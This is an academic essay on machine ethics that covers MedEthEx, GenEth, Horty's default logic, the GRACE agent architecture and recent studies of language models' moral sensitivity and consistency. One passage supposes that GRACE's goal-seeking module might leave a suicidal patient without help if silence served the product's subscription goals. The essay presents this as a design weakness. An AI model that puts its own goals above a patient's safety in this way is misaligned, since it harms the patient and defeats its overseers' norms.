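The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines (Anderson, Anderson and Armen 2006, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*). They started with medicine. Their program MedEthEx advised health workers on one dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Three pro tanto duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming the patient, and to do the patient good.

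In one of their cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The worker should accept his decision if he refuses because of long-held religious beliefs, but she should try again to change his mind if he refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines, because then the decision is not fully his own. MedEthEx learned from a few such verdicts the general principle that a worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good.

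Anderson and Anderson (2014) point out in *GenEth*, a paper on a later program, that no simple sum of weighted duties can reproduce a principle like this. The invented numbers below show why. Each is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting the refusal, with the duty to do good left out.

| Why the patient refuses | What refusing will do to him | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | The worker should |
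|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Probably kill him | −2 | +4 | Try again |
| Irrational fear | Harm him slightly | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Religious belief | Probably kill him | −3 | +4 | Accept |

Let a point of autonomy have weight *a* and a point of harm avoided have weight *h*. The right verdict for the frightened patient who risks slight harm requires 2*h* > 2*a*, so *h* must be greater than *a*. The right verdict for the religious patient requires 4*h* < 3*a*, so *h* must be less than three quarters of *a*. No positive weights satisfy both. A more complicated score could give the right verdicts, so this is an argument only against adding duties up, not against all scores.

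GenEth extends the method to any field. An ethicist describes a case, gives each act a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and names the better act. The program subtracts the worse act's scores from the better act's. In one published example, a driver has just changed lanes to avoid an object, the other lane is clear, and the car can either take over or leave him alone. The two acts score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but taking over scores −1 on respecting the driver's autonomy and leaving him alone scores 1. The ethicist names leaving him alone as the better act, so the differences are (0, 0, 2).

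GenEth then applies inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule that fits every example. It starts with a rule so loose that every act counts as better than every other, and tightens it until it no longer favours any act the ethicist rejected. For the driver who changed lanes, one condition is enough: the autonomy difference must be at least −1. In the next case the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead of him, and the ethicist thinks the car should take over. The differences are now (0, 2, −2), which the rule would exclude. GenEth therefore learns a rule with two alternatives. One act is better than another if

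Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1),

where Δ is the difference between the two acts' scores on a duty. From two verdicts the program has learned that keeping the car in its lane overrides the driver's autonomy. If a later case has the same scores as an earlier one but the opposite verdict, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a morally relevant feature or use a finer scale.

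After six cases, the driving rule had five alternatives. One ranks an act higher if it better keeps the car in its lane, and another ranks an act higher if it better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and steer him back. Taking over ranks higher under the first alternative and leaving him alone ranks higher under the second, so the rule ranks each act above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule learned from so few cases does not cover everything, and expect further cases to refine it. A verdict on this case would fix the problem, but someone has to think of the case first.

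To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. Also, 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, but because saying nothing is also a decision, a clinic's assistant cannot always avoid making them.

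### A logic for reasons that defeat one another

GenEth's rules rank acts but do not represent the reasons for them separately. In a book on how reasons support actions and conclusions, the philosopher John Horty (2012) developed a logic that does represent them. He adapted it from default logic, which computer scientists had devised for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A *default* is a rule of the form X → Y, such as "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly". If X is true, it is a reason for Y. But if Tweety is also a penguin, a stronger default supports the conclusion that Tweety cannot fly.

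The counselling case needs two defaults to begin with:

- δ₁: the client spoke in confidence → tell nobody
- δ₂: the client has threatened an identifiable person → alert the duty psychologist

The clinic gives δ₂ priority over δ₁, written δ₁ < δ₂. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty defines a default as *triggered* if its condition holds and *defeated* if a stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion. The client has made his threat in confidence, so both defaults are triggered, δ₂ defeats δ₁, and the assistant should alert the psychologist.

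Then the client explains that he is rehearsing a play, and that the words about Friday were one of his lines. This is not a stronger reason for silence. It removes the reason to raise the alarm, because nobody has made a threat. Horty represents such facts by a further kind of default whose conclusion is that another default is *excluded*, or "out". An excluded default cannot be triggered, even if its condition seems to hold:

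- δ₃: the words are a line from a play → δ₂ is out

If the psychologist discovers that the play does not exist, a fourth default excludes δ₃ in turn, and the alarm is justified again.

| What is known | Triggered | Defeated | Excluded | The assistant should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | δ₁ | none | none | Tell nobody |
| The promise and the threat | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | Alert |
| Also, it is a line from a play | δ₁, δ₃ | none | δ₂ | Tell nobody |
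| Also, there is no such play | δ₁, δ₂, δ₄ | δ₁ | δ₃ | Alert |

Whether a consideration is defeated or excluded affects what the assistant owes afterwards. Horty identifies reasons with the conditions of triggered defaults, so a defeated promise is still a reason. This fits Ross's view that someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes something to the person she let down. An excluded threat, such as a line from a play, is not a reason at all, so the assistant owes nobody an apology for ignoring it.

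Excluding a reason can leave weaker reasons in force. Horty imagines a captain who orders soldiers to do something, a major who orders them not to, and a colonel who tells them to ignore the major. The soldiers should now obey the captain, although he ranks below the major. Similarly, when the client mentions the play, the threat is excluded, but the promise, which had lower priority, still counts. Several philosophers have suggested that excluding a reason just means reducing its weight to nothing, and Horty once worked out a theory of this kind, on which a reason is excluded if its priority falls below some threshold. That theory gets these cases wrong because it would exclude every weaker reason too.

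A promise can exclude a reason, just as facts about the case can. In an example Horty takes from Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only the boy's interests. The harm to public education would normally be a reason against the school, but the promise excludes it. Further defaults can also set priorities, so these need not be fixed in advance. One default could give danger priority over secrecy because the law requires it, and another could determine which authority prevails if the law and a professional code disagree.

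The logic does not supply priorities that nobody has written down. If the clinic had not ranked δ₁ and δ₂, there would be two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which the assistant stays silent and one in which it raises the alarm. Horty discusses several ways to proceed, such as picking one set arbitrarily or accepting only the conclusions that all the sets share. In the counselling case, the two sets share no conclusion that would help the woman.

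Another limitation is that defeat always compares one default with another. Suppose the client has named no day, but he has bought a knife, followed the woman home twice and stopped taking his medication. Perhaps none of these facts alone should override confidentiality, but together they should. A priority order over single defaults cannot express this, so somebody would have to write a default for the combination. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) devotes a section to how reasons add up.

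### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use Horty's logic in an AI agent. They object to what they call flattening, in which a single trained policy both pursues the agent's goals and respects its norms. Nobody can then see why the agent did something, challenge the norm it followed, or check its norms separately from the rest of its behaviour. Their design divides the work among three modules.

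The *moral module* contains the reasons and their priorities, and uses them to work out which kinds of action are permissible, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk". The *decision-making module* is the original agent, which could be a language model. It chooses whichever specific action of a permitted kind best serves the agent's goals, such as dialling a number. The *guard* blocks the chosen action if it isn't of a permitted kind. A *moral advisor* outside the system, who might be a person or a committee, says which action was wrong, what the agent should have done instead, and why.

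Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant called TherapAI. It starts with two defaults, protecting private information and following the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority. A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The decision-making module can't send help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing, and the guard allows this.

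The advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module has no default to that effect, so it adds one:

foreseeable harm → report the risk

It also gives the new default priority over every default triggered in the criticised case, which here was only the one about private information. If the decision-making module had failed to apply an existing default, the moral module would have passed the criticism on to that module instead.

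Next the patient sends the same message but adds that he does not want anyone to intervene. The duty to report now defeats privacy, but it also conflicts with the patient's wish, and the system does not rank the two. The moral module therefore permits both reporting and staying silent, and the decision-making module chooses between them. Jahn and colleagues suggest it could consider how likely the patient is to hurt himself, whether help would arrive in time, and its own therapeutic goal. In their example, it decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

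The example shows how the system would be corrected and where its design is weakest. The optimising module now decides whether to let a man hurt himself, although GRACE was supposed to keep moral questions out of that module. If silence served the agent's goal better, perhaps because patients cancel their subscriptions after a visit from the police, the guard would have no basis for blocking it. The advisor could add the missing priority later, but that may be too late for this patient. Such gaps will keep appearing, because new defaults gain priority only over those they have already conflicted with. A cautious clinic could require the assistant to call a person whenever the moral module permits two incompatible actions.

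GRACE is still mostly a design. Lisa Dargasz, who co-wrote the proposal, has published two proof-of-concept programs, one for an agent trained by reward and one for language models, and the group is building a full version. It plans to measure how much the moral module reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and how well the system incorporates advice from real overseers. Until those tests are done, there is little evidence about how well GRACE would work with actual patients, whose messages don't come with labels such as "foreseeable harm".

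### Testing a plan against moral theory

The quality of an overseer's corrections depends on the overseer's judgement. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose taking the principles from moral theory instead. They argue that no collection of facts about what people do or approve of can establish what anyone ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. They would use machine learning to find out the facts, but not to decide what is right.

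An AI system of this kind would contain *action plans*, each stating an act and the reasons for it. Kim and colleagues test every plan against three principles: that its reasons could apply generally, that it produces at least as much overall benefit as any other ethical plan available, and that it respects other people's autonomy. The first principle comes from Kant. It requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could do the same thing while those reasons still applied to her.

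Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display in a shop because she would like one and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those two reasons stole, shops would lock up their goods and she could no longer get away with it, so her plan fails the test. The test comes from moral theory, and a machine can find out how shopkeepers would respond by collecting their answers. Similarly, an ambulance driver's plan to save time by using the siren on every trip fails if other drivers would ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did this.

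The clinic's assistant could test two plans. The first is to repeat a client's secret whenever doing so would be useful. This plan fails because clients would stop telling counsellors secrets if every counsellor did this. The second is to alert somebody whenever a client threatens an identifiable person. Its success depends on whether clients would still make such threats to counsellors they knew would report them. The judges in the Tarasoff case disagreed about roughly this question, and a dissenting opinion warned that patients would stop confiding. Kim and colleagues' method has the advantage of turning a moral disagreement into one that evidence could help to settle.

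However, the tests classify plans as acceptable or unacceptable, which is not the same as weighing. In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, she will certainly hit the pedestrian, which violates his autonomy. If she brakes, the car behind may crash into hers, but she can still rationally believe that a crash is avoidable, even if avoiding it is unlikely. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so she must brake. The reasoning is the same even if the vehicle behind is a coach carrying fifty children and a crash is 90 per cent likely. Most people would want the answer to depend at least a little on those facts.

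### Can anyone write down what matters?

Many moral philosophers doubt that any list of reasons could be adequate. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that a kind person's knowledge of what kindness requires is a sensitivity, something like perception, that nobody can put into a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically would strike the kind person as wrong, because the rules had never captured everything she knew, not because she had changed her mind.

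The default about threats illustrates the problem. A client with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe in detail how he might push a stranger under a train, because the thought horrifies him. Another may say he will kill his brother if his brother is late again. A third may use a phrase that is a threat in English but a joke in his first language. An experienced counsellor knows that none of these is a reason to raise the alarm, and she would recognise other such cases that she could not have listed in advance.

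The philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that morality does not need principles at all. He started from holism about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason in one context but not in another, which McKeever and Ridge (2007) discuss in *Turning on Default Reasons*. For example, if I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

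Horty's logic provides part of an answer, and *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), an article that preceded the book, applies it to Dancy's argument. In the counselling case, the words about Friday were a reason to alert the psychologist until the client mentioned the play. After that, they were no longer a reason, although the defaults had not changed. Holism is therefore compatible with a fixed set of principles, as long as some of them determine when others do not apply.

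This does not answer McDowell, who could accept that any one exception can be written down and still deny that anyone could write them all. Kim and colleagues observe that critics of moral rules readily accept that people use them in moral reasoning. GenEth and GRACE are also designed for incomplete lists, and add to them whenever somebody points out a mistake. A clinic may find this acceptable where mistakes do little harm, such as when the assistant sends one reminder too many, but it is harder to accept where each missing default is discovered because somebody was hurt.

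### Perception from a model, weighing from a logic

Defenders of explicit reasons have a better reply now than they did in 2006. Language models have been trained on text about plays, obsessive thoughts and quarrels between brothers, so one could read the client's message and identify which facts hold, and a logic could then apply the clinic's priorities to those facts. Nobody would have to define "threat", because the model would judge whether the message contained one. Kim and colleagues already assign fact-finding to machine learning, and Jahn and colleagues allow the guard to use neural networks to interpret what it observes.

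The division is less clean than it looks. The model will rarely be certain that a message is a threat, but δ₂ needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose how probable a threat must be before it counts. Suppose that staying silent about a real threat would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the probability of a threat is *p*, the assistant should raise the alarm when

9*p* > 1 − *p*,

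which means when *p* is above 0.1. If a false alarm were as bad as a missed threat, the figure would be 0.5. Choosing it involves comparing the danger to the woman with the harm to the client, which is the comparison the priorities were meant to settle. The clinic can at least write this figure down too. It is harder to do so if the model silently takes account of the consequences when it decides whether to call something a threat.

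The logic will also pass on any mistake the model makes. If a verdict depends on five facts, and the model gets each right 97 per cent of the time independently of the others, it will get all five right only about 86 per cent of the time. Some mistakes won't affect the verdict, but if the model misses the threat, the logic will validly yield the verdict that the assistant should tell nobody. The proposal therefore depends crucially on how well models detect such facts, which researchers have begun to measure.

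One could object that such a composite, even if it worked, would only be a well-supervised machine. Sarma holds that outside constraints do not turn a system into an agent, and the guard in GRACE resembles the one who seizes the cashier's wrist. But if the moral module's conclusions guide the decision-making module before the guard has to intervene, reasons help produce actions as well as block bad ones. Jahn and colleagues leave open whether this would make the system a moral agent, and treat it only as if it were one.

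On Lazar's definition, a composite that recognised, weighed and acted on the reasons in its list would have some normative competence within that list. Those who think competence requires endorsement would reply that no part of the composite holds the norms as its own, since the advisor can quickly replace them all. A nurse who follows a hospital protocol is in a similar position, because the hospital can change the protocol without asking her. We still consider her competent, largely because she notices when the protocol doesn't fit her patient and calls a doctor.

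The composite may be unable to do this. Suppose a client threatens nobody but mentions that his neighbour has gone away for the week and left a toddler alone in the flat. A language model would very probably recognise that the child needs help. But if the clinic's list covers only threats, the only default this case triggers in the logic is confidentiality. The assistant must then tell nobody, and it does worse than the language model inside it might have done alone.

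The clinic could let the model propose new reasons as it came across them. Similarly, GRACE in principle lets the agent challenge the list, though the advisor has the final say. If the advisor has to approve each proposal first, the child has to wait until the advisor reads it. If the model may act on its own proposal, the clinic again relies on the model's judgement about which facts matter and how much.

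## Whether language models notice the duties in a case

An assistant cannot weigh a duty it has not noticed. Researchers call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation *moral sensitivity*. They have tested it mostly by giving models short written cases and asking what matters in them. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they tested very different models and partly because they did not all measure the same thing.

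### Predicting verdicts

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that judged the morality of everyday acts. They trained it on Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. *Discerning What Matters* grants that Delphi models common moral intuitions effectively, but argues, by comparison with mathematics, that predicting people's verdicts differs from moral reasoning. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A system that perfectly predicted their answers might therefore say that 8 divided by a half is 4, when it is 16. Similarly, Delphi could learn that people condemn reading a sister's diary, yet fail to identify anything that makes it wrong.

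Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the difference formally. What they call the value problem is to predict, for a moral question *q*, how the judgements *j* of a population π are distributed:

*P*(*j* | *q*, π).

The norm problem is to take a question and a moral theory and produce a judgement, with a justification that validly derives the judgement from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can solve this problem without solving the value problem, and vice versa. Suppose 70 per cent of people think the counselling assistant should call the duty psychologist. A model that answers "call" with a probability of 0.7 has solved the value problem, even if it was responding only to the word "hurt". If another model is given a theory on which promises are absolute and correctly derives that the assistant must stay silent, it has solved the norm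 problem, even though most people disagree with its answer.

Kierans and colleagues think that existing tests mostly measure values, though some claim to measure more. Many rely on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. But a high score for caring about harm doesn't show that a model could apply a particular moral theory. Utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm, but utilitarians add up everyone's harms, while Kantians forbid using one person merely as a means to spare others. Kierans and colleagues want experts to build datasets that record what each theory implies. These would show whether a model can apply a theory it has been given, but a counsellor starts without one and first has to see what is at stake. Kierans and colleagues call this the feature problem and say that nobody has a general method for solving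 it.

### Tidy cases and cluttered cases

*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments on this first step. In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public analysed twelve moral cases taken from published datasets. They listed the relevant features, gave each a weight, explained why it mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. The researchers then asked 590 other people to compare pairs of analyses and choose the better one on each of these five points. The questions called the writers of both analyses "participants".

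The researchers used these choices to calculate a coefficient for each model, with the formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. A positive coefficient means assessors tended to prefer the model's analyses to the public's. GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so assessors would prefer its analysis about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models were also significantly better than the public at this, and no model was significantly worse on any of the five points.

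The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words from them, and the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a coefficient of −0.35, meaning assessors would prefer its analysis about 41 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting the features. But no model was significantly worse at explaining why the features it had found mattered, or at drawing a conclusion from them.

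Clutter may not have caused the drop, because the researchers used twelve different cases instead of adding clutter to the original twelve. The two experiments therefore also differed in subject matter, vocabulary, and whether the cases could have appeared in the models' training data. Any of these differences might explain the drop.

The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human analyses for each case but took each model's first answer. All six models are also much less capable than today's. The second experiment included analyses by professional philosophers, which assessors rated no higher than the public's. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help people notice what matters in an everyday case, or perhaps lay assessors do not reward what it adds.

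### What distraction changes

In a later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 short cases set among friends, at work, in public institutions and among outsiders. They used Moral Foundations Theory only to vary the moral concerns in the cases, so the objection that the theory measures values hardly affects their study. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without added distractions.

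The researchers used three kinds of distraction. They put a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant emotional story before the case, added irrelevant details to the case itself, as if the counselling case had mentioned the colour of the client's coat, or put an unrelated chat between a user and an AI system before the case. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and almost always agreed that these details made no moral difference.

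Nobody had to decide whether a model's list was correct. Earlier studies had found that models do well on clean cases, so Kilov and colleagues asked only whether a model listed the same features once the distraction was there. They used software that turns a piece of text into a vector, here a string of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

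cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The researchers took the score for each feature's closest match in the other list and averaged these scores over the case.

The eight models had average scores between 0.80 and 0.86. Kilov and colleagues also compared lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases to see what a low score would look like, and these averaged 0.61. The score of a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about that level under several distractions, so the method can detect at least some failures. The distractions did change how many features most models listed. The researchers interpret this as a change in how finely the models divided up the same content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral shift.

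That worry is serious, because an average can hide the loss of one decisive fact. Suppose an assistant lists ten features of the counselling case, but with a distraction it lists only nine and misses the threat. If the nine match at 0.88, and the closest thing to the threat on the shorter list scores 0.60, the average is

(9 × 0.88 + 0.60) / 10 ≈ 0.85.

This is within the range that Kilov and colleagues found, yet the assistant would have no reason to call anyone. They also note that a model could pass by giving nearly the same generic list every time. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would also be very similar.

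Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came to a less reassuring conclusion using the same thirty stories. In their main test, a model chose between two acts, one of which broke a common moral rule. In one clear case, the choice was between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring him. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the act that followed the rule, as a share of the probability it gave to both:

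*p*(follows) / (*p*(follows) + *p*(violates)).

If a model gave "help" a probability of 0.6 and "ignore" 0.2, its figure would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For one model, putting an unpleasant story first, such as one about a foul smell, lowered this figure in clear cases by more than 30 per cent on average.

That model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered its figure too, so extra text of any kind may have confused it. The effects on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, were much more limited. An unpleasant story made it significantly less likely to follow the rule in clear cases, but not in difficult ones. The stories also didn't significantly change its judgements of 500 everyday acts from Norm Bank, or of 250 people who had asked strangers on Reddit whether they had behaved badly.

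The smaller models' reasoning suggests one way a distraction can affect a moral choice. Qwen3 4B, which had read a story about an untidy roommate before the choice, reasoned that the user might therefore be in a bad mood, which might influence the decision. The model was predicting what someone would do when it should have been judging what they ought to do, much as Delphi predicted verdicts. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect of the stories but did not remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

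The two studies are compatible because Kilov and colleagues compared lists of features, while Shaw and colleagues compared choices. A counselling assistant could list the promise and the danger every time, yet still be more likely to keep silent after a story about a foul smell. Such an assistant would look stable only in the first study. The models also differed. Kilov and colleagues tested mostly large models and let them reason at length. In the other study, three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, and the main test required almost immediate answers. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to record both the features and the choices of the same models on the same cases.

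### Marking answers against experts' criteria

A model that lists the same features every time may still be listing the wrong ones. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 53 people with a background in moral philosophy to write down what a good analysis should contain. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to decide for itself. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying what is relevant, and the rest concern the reasoning or how useful and safe the advice is.

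Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones should score 100, and one that does the opposite should score 0. The researchers had people check the marks on 100 dilemmas. On the group of answers it handled worst, the model chosen as marker scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy.

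*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) applied the original criteria to 13 models' answers to the 500 public dilemmas. Scores ranged from 63.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 75.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 70.9. Whether that is a poor result depends on what people would score. Experts who wrote careful analyses of 30 of the dilemmas averaged 0.53, and others who argued for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, so the criteria do not seem to favour either side. If 0.53 means 53 out of 100, the experts did worse than all 13 models. But the formula in *MoReBench* runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 is equivalent to about 77 out of 100, which would put the experts ahead. The experts also wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

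Zhu and Lazar argue that the models' scores understate their ability to recognise relevant considerations. Nobody fits every such consideration into a single answer, so leaving one out does not show that a model failed to recognise it. They gave models the experts' task of writing criteria, using 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how many of the experts' points appeared in the models' criteria.

| Model | Experts' points found in the model's criteria (%) | Score of the model's own analysis |
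|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The 89 per cent measures only how much of the experts' list the model covered, which is not agreement in the usual sense. A model isn't penalised for adding points that the experts left out, so a long list has an advantage. The instructions also prompt the model to look for considerations by requesting every important one. Small models did nearly as well as large ones, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's own analyses were much weaker. So either this knowledge is very common among language models or the test is too easy to tell them apart.

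Llama 3.2 3B, which is in this table, was also the model most affected by Shaw and colleagues' stories. It can apparently name most of what experts consider relevant when asked for a list, and still choose differently in a clear case because of an unrelated story. The two studies used different dilemmas, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a good list as evidence of what a model will take into account when it decides.

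Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made. A fixed set of criteria gives a model no credit for a relevant fact that the people who wrote the criteria did not foresee, as Kierans and colleagues also complain. However, nearly half of the models' extra points were about how to reason well, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. On the substance of the dilemmas, meaning consequences, duties and roles, the totals were close, with 1,448 points made only by the models and 1,330 made only by the experts.

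Zhu and Lazar's other explanation for the scores is the wording of the criteria. One criterion reads "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected". Suppose an answer to the counselling case discusses the client, the woman and the clinic in separate paragraphs. A strict marker could say that it never enumerated them, even though it considered all three. If the criterion had a weight of 3 out of 40 and the answer earned 28 on the other criteria, it would score 28/40, or 70 per cent. With the wording "Considers the stakeholders affected", the same answer would score 31/40, or 77.5 per cent.

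The experts were originally instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this requirement and rewrite those that failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. They rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of this increase corrects an unfairness, but a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original wording had been fair. Some of the stricter wording also had a purpose. According to Zhu and Lazar, experts often required an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affects the overall reasoning. An assistant that mentions the danger to the woman and then ignores it would rightly fail that criterion. Under the new wording, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run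 on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models tested, scored 89.9. Because these scores are so close, the rewritten criteria seem more likely to measure mostly whether an answer mentions the right things than how well it reasons about them.

### Cases that nobody has prepared

Whoever writes a case has already done much of the noticing. *Discerning What Matters* describes how the writer keeps the details that matter and leaves out irrelevant ones such as the weather, uses words like "steal" or "save" that signal what is at stake, and ends with a question that calls for a moral judgement. Even an odd detail is a clue, because readers assume the writer had a reason to include it.

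The counselling case also makes the duties easier to notice. It includes a promise, a threat, a name and a day within a few sentences, followed by the question of what the assistant should do. In a working clinic, the promise would be in a form that the client accepted six weeks earlier. The client might make the remark about Friday between a complaint about his landlord and a question about sleeping pills, and nobody would tell the assistant that a moral question had come up.

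In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 studies of moral competence in language models published between 2020 and 2025, and found that nearly all of them prepared their cases in this way. They judged that only one, from 2021, gave models a raw stream of information and left them to pick out what mattered. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging. Good counsellors do this constantly, for instance when they ask a client what he means by "hurt". Snoswell and colleagues liken the usual approach to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent. The figure is rhetorical, but even the studies that added distractions gave models a case and asked them to analyse it.

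Video tests give models less help than written cases, because nobody has put the scene into words. *EgoNormia* (2025) tests whether models that can process images understand social norms in first-person video. Zhu and Lazar report that the best models available to its researchers performed far below humans. Those models are now more than a year old, and a wrong answer can reflect either ignorance of a norm, such as steadying a stranger who stumbles, or a failure to detect the stumble. Snoswell and colleagues add that even a video test uses a clip that someone has cut around an important moment, so it cannot show whether a model would have recognised that moment in an afternoon of ordinary footage. They recommend testing models on the long, unedited records that a working system would receive.

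Such a test would also penalise false alarms, unlike a test that rewards long lists of considerations. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads 10,000 messages, of which ten contain a real threat. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 messages. The duty psychologist receives about 109 alerts, of which only about one in twelve is real. If she starts to skim them, she could miss the message about Friday even though the assistant flagged it.

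## Whether language models weigh principles consistently

The clinic cannot tell from one verdict whether its assistant weighed the woman's safety against the promise or just reacted to the word "hurt". It can learn more from verdicts on many related cases, because weighing produces a pattern across them. Researchers have looked mainly for two patterns, monotonicity and transitivity.

Verdicts are *monotonic* if strengthening a fact that favours a verdict, with everything else unchanged, never reverses that verdict. For example, an assistant that alerts a psychologist when a client threatens to break a colleague's arm should also alert her when he threatens to break the colleague's neck.

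Verdicts are *transitive* if, whenever x is worse than y and y is worse than z, x is also worse than z. Suppose the assistant has three ways to get a client through a bad evening, and each breaches a duty to him. It can tell his sister his secret (confidentiality), lie to him about his test results (honesty), or leave him alone for an hour (care). Comparing them in pairs, it judges telling worse than lying, lying worse than leaving, and leaving worse than telling. If *w* measured how wrong each act was, then

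*w*(telling) > *w*(lying) > *w*(leaving) > *w*(telling),

and telling the secret would have to be worse than itself. Whichever act the assistant chose, it would have judged another one less bad.

### What a fair test holds fixed

Ross left the order of duties to be judged case by case. In his own example, preventing an accident outweighs a promise to meet a friend, but helping a stranger push his car would not outweigh a promise to bring a diabetic friend her insulin. Fidelity ranks below beneficence in the first case and above it in the second, without inconsistency. A fair test therefore has to compare the same few acts, in the same circumstances, in every pair, rather than ask about "fidelity" and "beneficence" in general or mix verdicts from different situations. It doesn't need a common unit for the duties, because a ranking is enough.

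Some philosophers doubt that it is fair to count every cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as a failure. Larry Temkin has argued that which considerations matter can depend on which two options one is comparing, so a cycle might sometimes be reasonable. But his argument gives no reason for a verdict to depend on which option is listed first.

Passing the test also proves little by itself, since an assistant that ranked wrongs alphabetically would be transitive. With three options, random answers would pass three times in four, because six of the eight possible patterns of answers are transitive. Passing by chance becomes less likely as the number of options grows. Seven options make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible patterns, of which only 5,040 are transitive, so random answers would pass about once in 416 attempts.

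### Seven values in pairs

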